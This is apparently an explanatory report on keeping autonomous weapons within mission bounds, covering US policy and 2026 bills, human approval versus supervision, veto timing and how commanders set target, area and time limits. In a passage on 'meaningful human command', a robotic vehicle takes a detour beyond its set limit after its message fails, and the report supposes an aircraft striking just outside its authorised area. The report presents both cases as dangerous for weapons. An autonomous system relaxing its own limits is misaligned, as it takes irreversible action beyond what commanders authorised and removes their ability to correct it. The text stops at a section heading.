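# Keeping autonomous weapons within a mission: halt and hand-off triggers, authenticated commands, audit logs and human supervision

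## What mission-bounded autonomy means and which rules ask for it

Under mission-bounded autonomy, a military system may select or engage targets by itself, but only within limits that a commander has set for one mission. These limits, called the mission bounds, specify which targets the system may attack, where, for how long and with what actions.

"Mission-bounded autonomy" is a descriptive label. No armed force appears to have published a doctrine under that name, and the US policy closest to the idea does not use the phrase. Its elements appear in that policy, several bills before Congress, and ordinary engineering practice in safety and computer security.

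Commanders and engineers rely on four controls to keep a system inside its bounds:

- Halt and hand-off triggers are conditions, such as an expired clock or a lost signal, that make the system either stop an engagement and go to a predefined safe state (halt) or pass the decision to a human before going on (hand-off).
- An authenticated command channel is a link on which the system can check who sent an order, that nobody has altered it, and that it is fresh and not a replay of an old one.
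- A tamper-evident log is a record in which investigators can detect later changes or deletions, which is what people usually mean in practice by an "immutable log".
- Human supervision means a person who watches and can intervene, either by approving each engagement first (human-in-the-loop) or by stopping engagements that would otherwise proceed (human-on-the-loop).

### Two categories of weapon

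US policy classifies weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. The Phalanx gun on many warships is an example. In its automatic mode it finds an incoming missile by radar, tracks it and fires, because the crew may have only seconds to respond. It counts as autonomous even if a sailor is watching and ready to override it, because the directive's definition includes weapons whose operators can override them.

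A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. For example, a gunner with a Javelin anti-tank missile picks a tank, locks the seeker onto it and fires, and the missile steers itself to the target. Software may also find and track potential targets, rank the chosen ones and time the shot, and the weapon is still semi-autonomous as long as a human decides what to attack.

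The directive also counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, even ones that lock on only after launch. This applies only if the crew's tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will have only the chosen targets in view when it switches on. A missile's classification can therefore depend as much on how a unit uses it as on its design.

Most of the hard cases depend on what counts as a "specific target group". The term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank or any other general class of target.

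The following invented mission, used from here on, illustrates that distinction. Twelve armed uncrewed aircraft under one supervisor search 4 km² for 30 minutes, looking for mobile radar vehicles that nobody has located beforehand. The commander has authorised a type of target within a set area and time, and the aircraft find the individual vehicles. If they may then strike without waiting for the supervisor's approval, they are autonomous weapon systems under the directive, however closely the supervisor watches.

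Suppose instead that a reconnaissance crew had found one radar battery and an operator had designated its vehicles before launch. The same aircraft would then be attacking the same vehicles semi-autonomously. The aircraft's owners would still have to treat them as autonomous weapons when seeking approval, because the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons only if they have no autonomous mode.

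### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive is internal policy of the US Defense Department. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. A later Deputy Secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved the version that took effect on 25 January 2023. It applies to the military services, the combatant commands and the rest of the department, and covers weapons from design through testing to use. It does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed platforms, mines or munitions that an operator steers by hand.

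Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary defines "failure", "fielding" and "target selection", but not that phrase. The department can therefore demand more judgment for one weapon than for another, but an outside reviewer has very little to measure a weapon against.

The directive does not require a human to approve each engagement. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that engages without such approval, and it sets out a procedure for fielding these weapons. A commander can exercise judgment earlier, when deciding whether to launch, where to send the weapon and what it may attack. For the twelve aircraft, much of that judgment could go into choosing the 4 km² and the 30 minutes.

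The policy comes nearest to mission-bounded autonomy in two requirements. Testing, training and doctrine must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame, an area and other constraints that match what its commander and operators intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. Halt and hand-off triggers are designed to meet the second requirement.

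The directive aims to limit, rather than eliminate, unintended engagements, meaning uses of force that damage people or objects the human operators did not intend to target. Under its definition of "failure", minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, but the definition gives no figure for those levels. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so a reviewer should ask which threshold the department applied to the weapon in question.

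Senior officials must also approve autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval requires the agreement of the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The main exemptions are for semi-autonomous weapons and for supervised defensive weapons that engage materiel (equipment, not people). For example, a Phalanx guarding a crewed ship against a sudden or massed missile attack needs no senior review. The twelve aircraft hunt for targets, so they need both approvals. They would need both again if a later change to their target set or operating environment took them outside what the officials had approved.

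Because the directive is policy rather than statute, the department can rewrite it. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, Congress enacted a section on notification of waivers under the directive in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026.

Britain's Ministry of Defence, in its 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement. It accepted that this involvement could be live supervision or limits on the system's operation that people set in advance. Well-drawn mission bounds could therefore meet much of the British requirement.

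### The revision ordered in June 2026

The 2023 text may be replaced. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue an updated directive and ordered annual reviews after that. ("Department of War" has been a secondary name for the Defense Department since September 2025.) *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September.

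No revised directive appears to be public as of early December 2026. The department may have missed the date, or it may have issued a text that has drawn little notice. Anyone relying on a paragraph of the 2023 version should therefore check that it is still in force.

Most of the memorandum is about adopting AI quickly. It orders agencies to remove barriers to adoption and bring in the newest models without delay. It also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and take corrective action. It does not mention the human-judgment test, so the Secretary remains free to keep, sharpen or drop that test.

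Under another clause, no company or adversary may be able to disable an AI system on which US forces depend, or to modify it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. This would prohibit a manufacturer's remote off-switch for a weapon, which a safety engineer might otherwise welcome.

The order also reopened an argument about definitions. The directive's 2023 text requires rigorous testing of any AI inside weapons, but it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific testing protocols for it, which is too strong a claim about weapons but a fairer one about software outside them.

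CSIS would close that gap by treating the "kill chain" itself as a weapon system, meaning the programs that combine data from many sensors, pick the targets and time the attack. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) prefers updating the existing terms. If, in the invented mission, a program on a distant server picked out the radar vehicles and sent coordinates to the aircraft, a reviewer who examined only the aircraft would miss the program that chose the targets. CSIS has the stronger position here, at least for mission bounds, because limits on targets have to apply to whatever selects them.

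### The bills of 2026

Members of Congress introduced several bills on military AI in June 2026. None of those described below is law.

U.S. Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. In the bill, "ultimate human responsibility" means the ability of a commander or operator to exercise "informed human agency", that is, to understand the setting in which the weapon operates, to supervise it and stop its use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law. This is more specific than "appropriate levels of human judgment".

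It is also heavily qualified. The design requirements apply "to the maximum extent practicable", and the duties to allow supervision and intervention apply only "when appropriate given system design". A contractor could try to argue that supervision is not appropriate for a weapon built to work without a data link.

Kelly's bill has stricter approval requirements. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees realistic testing of new weapons, would have to certify an autonomous weapon before fielding, after an independent team had tried to jam, spoof and manipulate it. This requirement covers weapons "capable of independently selecting and engaging targets without human supervision". It seems to include the twelve aircraft, because the clause depends on what a weapon is capable of, although their program office could argue that having a supervisor exempts them.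 The bill would also create a central repository for incidents and near misses.

U.S. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act (S. 4697), on 8 June, and it was referred to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Of all these texts, it comes closest to writing mission-bounded autonomy into law. The bill would require limits on each system's authorised actions, targets and "geographic, temporal, and contextual scope", which the system could not widen without explicit human authorisation. A named commander would be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI had contributed to choosing the target.

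The HALO Act also covers more weapons than the directive. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select *and* engage targets alone, while Schiff's definition covers one that can identify, select *or* engage them. The Act's requirements extend to semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, prioritise or recommend targets. The Act would also bar an uncrewed aircraft that lost its communications link from selecting and attacking a target that no authorised operator had already chosen. In the invented mission, nobody has chosen individual radar vehicles in advance, so an aircraft that lost its link ten minutes into the search could attack nothing for the remaining twenty unless the link came back.

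The directive calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit, but it does not require a record of each engagement. The Kelly and Schiff bills would both require records of target-selection data, decision logic and operators' actions, detailed enough for a review afterwards. Neither bill's record-keeping clause mentions protecting the records from alteration.

These texts give even less detail on command channels. The directive requires cybersecurity and anti-tamper measures in proportion to the harm that unauthorised interference could do, but it does not specify how a weapon should verify an order. For both of these controls, a reviewer therefore has to consult engineering standards as well.

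### The defense authorization bill

The proposal with the best chance of becoming law was a framework for autonomous weapons in the Senate's draft of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defense policy and authorises most defense spending. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished the draft on 10 June. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) lists the two versions of the bill as H.R. 8800 in the House and S. 4784 in the Senate.

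The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the wording to a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and substantial portions to the version of his bill that Kelly wrote with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's Republican majority accepted the wording into the base text. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026), published by Cronkite News in Arizona, describes Kelly's part.

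The framework would put the directive's human-judgment test and senior review process into statute, so that a Secretary could no longer remove them by issuing a new directive. It would add Kelly's "ultimate human responsibility" and require systems to allow supervision, intervention and manual control, and to keep records of how they selected targets. It would also create an incident repository and bar autonomous systems and AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

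The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary lists permission to set up a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. The framework relies heavily on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, but the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Losing testing staff would make the statutory duty to test much less effective.

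Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcomed the Senate's efforts but found important gaps in civilian protection. In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include robust guardrails in the final bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators worked out from its own version of the defense bill and the one the House passed on 22 July. The next day, The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) called it the compromise bill. It had not yet become law.

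The committee's June draft does not show whether the negotiators kept the framework. The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), opens with titles on procurement and on research and testing. Their section headings include operational autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels and standards for autonomous defences against small drones, but nothing on human judgment in the use of force. The framework could still be in a later title. Until someone can cite its section number in the negotiated text, and then in a signed act, a reviewer should treat it as a committee's proposal and hold a weapon program to the directive.

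## Choosing between human approval and human supervision

If the human does nothing, a weapon that requires approval (human-in-the-loop) holds its fire, while a weapon under supervision (human-on-the-loop) attacks. In a third arrangement, human-out-of-the-loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets without human input.

Suppose one of the twelve aircraft in the invented mission finds a radar vehicle while its supervisor is busy on the radio. The aircraft circles and waits if it needs approval, but counts down and strikes if it is only under supervision.

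The usual definitions for weapons come from *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It presented the three categories as already in use and quoted a US Air Force prediction that humans would increasingly be "on the loop". DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, found the phrase "in the loop" as early as 1965, in a review of artificial intelligence for NASA that divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without.

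These terms do not match the categories of Directive 3000.09, which counts a weapon with a human on the loop as autonomous. Human Rights Watch (2013) matched such weapons to a subclass in the directive's first version, the "human-supervised autonomous weapon system". But the reference entry *Warfare* (2026) gives "semi-autonomous" as another name for on-the-loop systems. A program office that followed that usage would misclassify the twelve aircraft and might skip the senior review. Classifying a weapon by what it does by default is safer than relying on its makers' label.

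### What each default costs

Human approval is slower because every engagement has to wait for an operator to see the target, think and answer. Under human supervision, the weapon attacks without waiting for the operator, who can oversee more weapons because most engagements need no action from a person.

An aircraft that needs human approval to attack cannot attack once it loses its data link, so an enemy can disarm it by jamming the link. A supervised aircraft keeps attacking without its supervisor, which in practice makes it an out-of-the-loop weapon just when an enemy is interfering with it. Designers can prevent this by adding a trigger that halts attacks when the link is lost, but the enemy can then disarm the supervised aircraft by jamming too.

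A distracted operator has much the same effect as a lost link. Under approval, the more likely error is a missed engagement, such as the radar vehicle driving away or an incoming missile getting through, whereas under supervision it is an unintended engagement. The choice of default therefore depends largely on which error would do more harm.

This comparison assumes that the person approving makes a real decision. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, treat the two roles as different in kind. As *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) summarises their taxonomy, a human in the loop is a necessary part of producing the outcome, while a human on the loop stands outside the process and can correct it. On this view, someone who must approve everything is a required step in the process, and provides no oversight if they approve as a matter of routine. An operator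 who approves every prompt has in effect changed the default from holding fire to firing. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites a similar warning from Bode and Watts, that "human-in-the-loop" can come to mean pressing a confirmation button with little idea of what the system is doing.

People also make bad decisions when no machine has made a suggestion. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, whose subtitle gives "meaningful human certification" as an alternative to human control, cites the pilots as an example of people who had too little time to decide well.

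### When a veto is real

A supervisor has an effective veto only if the time from when the system sends a target to the display until a stop order takes effect is shorter than the time to weapon release.

Suppose that each of the twelve aircraft releases its weapon 20 seconds after selecting a target. The other figures below are also illustrative.

| Step | Seconds | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| The console displays the target | 1 | 1 |
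| The supervisor notices it | 4 | 5 |
| The supervisor assesses it | 10 | 15 |
| The supervisor decides to stop the attack | 1 | 16 |
| The order crosses the link and takes effect | 2 | 18 |

The stop takes effect with two seconds to spare. If the link occasionally takes five seconds instead of two, the stop arrives at 21 seconds, one second too late. A program office should calculate this margin using the slowest times it expects in combat, because averages would hide such cases.

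Suppose a second aircraft selects a target at the same moment. The supervisor notices both alerts but can assess only one target at a time, so the second assessment runs from 16 to 26 seconds. Deciding takes one more second and the link takes two, so the stop takes effect at 29 seconds, nine seconds too late.

With these figures, the stop for the *n*th simultaneous target takes effect after 7 + 11*n* seconds. The seven seconds cover display, noticing and the link, and each target adds eleven for assessment and decision. If all twelve aircraft found targets at once, the last stop would take effect after 139 seconds, and the supervisor could stop only one of the twelve in time.

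One way around this is a single command that stops every aircraft, which the supervisor can use before assessing the targets. Without the ten seconds of assessment, that command would take effect at 8 seconds. Designers could also make the aircraft queue, so that no countdown starts until the supervisor has dealt with the previous target. Both remedies lose some of the speed that made supervision attractive, and if the supervisor stopped every aircraft every time, the system would in effect require human approval.

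Under human approval, with the same figures, permission to attack the second vehicle would arrive at 29 seconds. The vehicle might have left by then, but the aircraft would not have attacked anything before the supervisor had assessed it.

The deadline also depends on the weapon. Nobody can recall a shell, so for a gun the deadline is the moment of firing. For a missile that an operator can divert in flight, the deadline is the last moment when aborting would still prevent the harm.

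A supervisor with time to decide may still decide badly if, for example, the image is too blurred to tell a radar vehicle from a lorry in ten seconds. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), which covers civilian AI agents, recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, and what happens afterwards, instead of just checking that an approval button exists. For a weapon, a reviewer should ask for timed trials in which supervisors had to stop wrong engagements, sometimes several at once.

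### How armed forces choose

Defence against incoming missiles and shells leaves people the least time to act. According to Human Rights Watch, Germany's Mantis, a gun system for protecting bases, can fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target about three kilometres away. At that point, the supervisor in the example above would still be noticing the alert. The military writer P. W. Singer, cited in the same report, put the time for overriding C-RAM, a land-based version of the Phalanx, at half a second and thought few operators would be willing to challenge the machine.

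Neither gun gives its operator a real veto over a single engagement. The operator can still switch the gun off after a first mistake, and much of the human judgment goes into deciding when to switch it on. Armed forces accept this because the guns shoot at munitions and stay where their owners put them, and because holding fire could kill the people the guns protect. Human Rights Watch agreed that such weapons seem less dangerous to civilians, but noted that falling fragments can injure people even after a successful interception.

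Human approval is possible at nearly this speed, at least formally. Israel's Iron Dome recommends a response to a rocket within a split second, and an operator must decide almost at once whether to fire.

These defences can also hit the wrong target. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Noel Sharkey (2018) blames the need for operators to veto attacks quickly. Sharkey is a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts campaigning for limits on autonomous weapons.

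Planned strikes are at the other extreme. In US doctrine, as DiNapoli describes it, the commander's decision is the fourth of six steps and comes after the staff has developed the target and matched a weapon to it. If that work has taken hours or days, another 18 seconds for approval adds almost nothing to the total time.

The hard choices concern targets that appear during an operation, for which US forces use a shortened version of the targeting process. Official statements on human involvement have become less strict. In 2021 an Army colonel responsible for defences against small drones told reporters that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". By 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. But critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned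 that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The invented mission is a case of this kind. If radar vehicles usually stay put for several minutes, the commander has time for an 18-second approval, and even for the 139 seconds needed to handle twelve at once. Supervision makes more sense if the vehicles move off sooner. An unreliable link is a weaker reason to choose supervision, because a link failure that blocks approvals also blocks vetoes.

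### Setting the mode by stakes and reversibility

Several writers would let the mission decide how much human involvement a weapon needs. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and the way the weapon performs its tasks, and the "then" part states the type of human control that the law would require. For the types, they adapt a scale by Sharkey, which runs from most to least human control:

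1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. The program lists targets and a human chooses among them.
3. The program selects a target and a human must approve it.
4. The program selects a target and a human has a limited time to veto it.
5. The program selects a target and attacks with no human involved.

The first three levels are all human-in-the-loop, although the human does far more of the thinking at level 1 than at level 3. Level 4 is human-on-the-loop.

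Two researchers at the US National Defense University have made similar proposals. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) proposes giving AI more latitude in gathering intelligence but requiring immediate human approval for designating and engaging targets. Their later essay, *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), calls for mandatory human approval once a situation passes set thresholds of escalation, but would allow more autonomy, with safeguards, in time-sensitive operations. The later proposal is more realistic about missile defence, but it also gives commanders an easy argument for dropping approval, since almost any operation can be described as time-sensitive.

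Civilian software engineering has a comparable rule. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends human review for high-stakes or irreversible actions and warns that too many hurried requests make the reviews worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests requiring approval for actions above a certain value and monitoring the rest.

When deciding whether a strike needs approval, a commander has to compare the harm from acting wrongly with the harm from waiting. A test of reversibility would seem to require approval for every strike, because nobody can undo one, but failing to shoot down a missile is irreversible too. In the invented mission, the aircraft could search and track under supervision, since a wrong turn is easy to correct, and request approval before releasing a weapon, since a strike on the wrong vehicle is permanent.

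The chosen mode offers little protection if someone can quietly change it. Human Rights Watch reported in 2012 that South Korea's SGR-1 sentry gun needed a human command to fire, but an engineering journal had reported that it also had an automatic mode. A reviewer should ask which modes a weapon has and who can switch between them.

### The case against "the loop"

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Defense Department to stop judging AI by whether a human is in or on the loop. He argues that the answer depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is on the loop if the process is keeping a safe distance, but in the loop if the process is driving the car. The same problem arises with the uncrewed "loyal wingman" aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside a crewed fighter. An Air Force secretary compared the pilot's job to calling plays in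 football, which leaves unclear whether the pilot is in the loop or on it. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, would consider the pilot out of the loop, because he applies that term to any human who gives only the initial order.

This objection is weaker when the question is about one specific decision. For example, a reviewer can get a definite answer by asking what happens when the wingman is about to release a weapon at a particular target and the pilot says nothing.

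DiNapoli argues more convincingly that the loop sets no standard for the quality of human involvement, so an inattentive operator still counts as in the loop. The veto calculation partly addresses this by checking that there is enough time to veto, but it cannot show that the operator is paying attention or understands the display.

He also argues that the loop draws attention to the person at the console and away from the people who designed it. His example is the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but federal accident investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. A reviewer who asked only whether a human was steering would have missed the design problem. DiNapoli's remaining objection is that the loop defines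 people by their position relative to a machine, when war is a human activity. This objection is more philosophical and gives a reviewer little to check.

The problem grows when software does much of the work before anyone sees a target. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) considers targeting systems built from AI agents that sift and combine intelligence. It argues that people cannot oversee these agents in real time without using another AI tool, which would itself have to interpret the data. DiNapoli replies to such arguments that a conductor does not need to play every instrument. But a conductor can hear the whole orchestra, while a weapons supervisor may see only what the software displays.

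### Control or command

DiNapoli proposes replacing the loop with "meaningful human control", a term that the campaign group Article 36 brought into diplomatic talks on autonomous weapons in 2014. States have never agreed on what it means. He considers control meaningful if a human "maintains the ability to understand and shape" the system's outcomes. People can exercise this control while designing and testing, operating or supervising the system, and less involvement at one stage requires more at another.

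Most rival definitions are stricter than DiNapoli's. ICRAC, Article 36 and the International Committee of the Red Cross all require some ability to intervene. The definitions by DiNapoli and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, do not. DiNapoli argues that this requirement conflicts with what states already do, since at least 30 countries use defensive systems with some autonomy.

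His own standard is too easy to meet. It can cover a C-RAM in fully automatic mode, on the grounds that its engineers built their judgment into the software. It also covers a supervisor who corrects a drone swarm after learning that some of the drones have acted against her intentions, even though they may already have killed the wrong people. The trade-off between stages is more useful. If a program office says its weapon does not need a veto, a reviewer can ask what additional testing makes up for not having one.

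Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, go further and would replace control with command. They build on "mission command", the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and within what limits, but letting them decide how. They credit the term "meaningful human command" to a 2023 paper by S. K. Devitt, who proposed that people set a weapon's permitted actions beforehand, much as patients write advance directives about their medical care. They argue mainly that constant oversight needs a constant link, which an enemy can jam, and that such oversight sacrifices the speed for which armies buy autonomous systems.

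A story about a robotic vehicle taking a wounded soldier to hospital illustrates the idea. The commander tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, the only workable detour adds 7%, and the vehicle's message does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it partway through.

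That is a sensible outcome for an ambulance but would be dangerous for a weapon. Suppose one of the twelve aircraft lost its link, found a radar vehicle just outside the authorised 4 km², and attacked it because that served the mission's purpose. The aircraft would have broken the limit meant to contain it, and later approval could not undo the strike. Hepworth and colleagues want certified bounds on a machine's behaviour, but the machine in their story relaxes one of its own limits. For weapons, command could replace live control only if the system could not relax its limits on the use of force.

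Those who want a human decision on every strike reject both proposals. The Pentagon removed several references to "control" from the 2023 directive, partly, an official said, because the word had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". Human Rights Watch, in its review of the directive, defended the word because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act of preventing harm. It wants a treaty banning both weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control and autonomous weapons that target people. Annett and Giordano, in their 2025 essay, accept that human approval takes time but argue that the delay allows a better assessment of the risk to civilians.

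Sharkey asks for more than human approval. He rejects level 3 on his scale, as well as levels 4 and 5, because people tend to accept what a computer suggests. He cites M. L. Cummings's experiment on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators who only had to approve the computer's recommendations became significantly less accurate when those recommendations were wrong. Sharkey would require the commander or operator to know the situation around the target at the time of the attack, take an active part in the decision, have time to deliberate, notice changes and be able to call off the attack quickly.

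In missile defence, those conditions would make a ship's crew wait while someone deliberates about a missile that is seconds away. The conditions are much more reasonable for the radar vehicles, if the vehicles stay in place long enough for someone to examine each one properly.

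## Writing the mission bounds

A commander can limit six things in a mission order: the targets, the area, the duration, the number of engagements, the actions the system may take, and the surroundings in which it may attack.

None of the main texts lists all six bounds. Directive 3000.09 lists a timeframe and a geographic area and covers the rest with the phrase "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". Schiff's U.S. Senate bill, the HALO Act, adds targets, actions and context but does not mention the number of engagements. A UN expert group's draft text covers that number under "scale", along with target types, area, duration and situations of use, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026). The draft does not list permitted actions.

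A limit restrains a weapon only if the weapon can measure what the limit refers to. An aircraft can check a 30-minute limit against its own clock, but to check "no civilians nearby" it needs a sensor that detects civilians. Without one, that limit is only an instruction to the people who launch the aircraft. The table applies this test to the twelve aircraft in the invented mission, with a cap of six strikes and a rule about civilians added for illustration.

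| Bound | In the invented mission | What each aircraft must measure |
|---|---|---|
| Target set | Mobile radar vehicles | Features that distinguish those vehicles from everything else in the area |
| Area | 4 km² | Its own position and the target's |
| Duration | 30 minutes | Time since the start |
| Number of engagements | Six strikes in all | Strikes so far, including those by the other eleven aircraft |
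| Permitted actions | Search, track, release one type of weapon | Its own mode and commands |
| Surroundings | No civilians within a set distance of the target | People and civilian vehicles, including any under cover |

A limit on duration is the easiest bound to enforce, because an onboard clock keeps running when an enemy jams the data link. Limits on actions are nearly as easy to enforce, because the aircraft's own software issues the commands. For example, Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Tan cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that an operator must make the final decision to attack. However, limiting the aircraft's actions does not limit their effects, and fragments from a permitted weapon can still hit a nearby house.

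Counting strikes toward a limit of six is harder for a group of aircraft. If they lose contact with each other after the fifth strike, two of them could each strike once more, bringing the total to seven. The commander can prevent this by giving six of the aircraft one strike each before launch, but then an aircraft with no strike left may be the one that finds the target.

A weapon's surroundings are the hardest bound to write. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent or where barriers keep them out. People enforce this limit by choosing the place and guarding it, which is practical because many of these weapons stay in one spot. They can't fence off 4 km² of enemy territory for a weapon to search.

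### A formation or a type of target

An autonomous weapon selects targets by comparing sensor readings with a target profile, a stored description of a kind of object that might include its shape, heat, speed or radio emissions. This profile determines what the weapon will attack, however the commander words the order.

Crews of close-in naval guns such as the Phalanx set minimum and maximum limits on an incoming object's speed and angle of approach. As Schraagen notes in *Bounded Autonomy*, the guns will also destroy friendly objects that fall within those limits.

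Target profiles suit some targets better than others. Missiles, radars and warships are military by nature, so recognising one largely settles whether it is a lawful target. A house or a lorry becomes a lawful target only through how the enemy uses it, which its shape and heat do not reveal. People are harder still to profile, because a soldier may surrender moments before a strike. In August an ICRC (2026) working paper proposed restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, which would include the radar vehicles.

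The directive's term "specific target group" sets a tighter limit than a type of target does. If an operator selects a formation of eight tanks that a reconnaissance crew is watching, the order covers only those eight, in a known place, and a person has looked at them and judged them to be lawful targets. An order to attack that model of tank covers every one the weapon finds, including tanks that belong to an ally or whose crews have surrendered. It has to rely on its other limits to cap the number of targets.

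Schraagen thinks a missile aimed at one target and a munition that searches for a class of targets are less different than they look, because people program the target parameters for both. He distinguishes "mission autonomy", in which people decide what a system should do and within what constraints, from "platform autonomy", in which the machine acts within those constraints. On his account, the two weapons differ only in how wide those constraints are.

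Schraagen is right that people set the parameters for both. But whoever writes a profile judges a class of objects, and nobody has yet looked at the particular vehicle the weapon will find. He acknowledges that a general class of targets raises the risk of false matches and a general search area raises the risk to civilians in populated places.

### Area and time

The directive requires a weapon to finish its task within the intended area and time, or else stop or ask an operator. In the first senior review, officials must verify that the weapon's design meets this rule. The checklist for the second review does not repeat this item, so a reviewer should ask for test results showing that the finished weapon meets the rule.

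The HALO Act would bar a system from changing its own scope without human authorisation. It would also require a "designated commander" to review the case before the system used force against previously unauthorised targets or materially expanded its target set or area. The bill does not define "materially". Its list of changes that need the commander's review omits duration, so a more junior person could apparently authorise an extra hour. The bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the system, who may be hard to reach during a 30-minute search.

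The legal case for tight limits starts from the fact that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon does not know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC argues that the commander must therefore judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. It treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation, although it acknowledges that views on this differ. It also doubts that a commander could anticipate the effects of a complex swarm well enough to judge this, in which case tight limits alone would not make the weapon lawful.

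The expected number of situations to judge grows with the area and duration of the search. If civilian vehicles enter the search area at random, at an average rate of 0.01 per square kilometre per minute, the expected number of entries over 4 km² and 30 minutes is 0.01 × 4 × 30 = 1.2. If the vehicles arrive independently, the number of entries follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of none is *e* to the power −1.2, or about 30%.

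| Search | Expected entries | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 4 km² for 30 minutes | 1.2 | 30% |
| 4 km² for 15 minutes | 0.6 | 55% |
| 4 km² for 7.5 minutes | 0.3 | 74% |
| 1 km² for 30 minutes | 0.3 | 74% |

A civilian vehicle that enters the area would not necessarily be struck. If the software mistook one civilian vehicle in twenty for a radar vehicle, the expected number of false matches would be 0.06 in the full mission and 0.015 with a quarter of the exposure. Real traffic also keeps to roads, so excluding the square kilometre that contains the main road might remove most of the entries.

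If the commander makes the search area smaller, the radar vehicles may be in the part left out. One way to reduce that risk is to open the area one square kilometre at a time, for 7.5 minutes each. With all twelve aircraft in the open square, each square gets as much searching as before. Only a quarter of the area is open at any moment, and the expected number of entries into open squares falls to 0.3. Someone would have to check each square just before it opened, since civilian vehicles might already be inside. A radar vehicle could also escape by driving into a square that had closed.

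### Maps with a ceiling on autonomy

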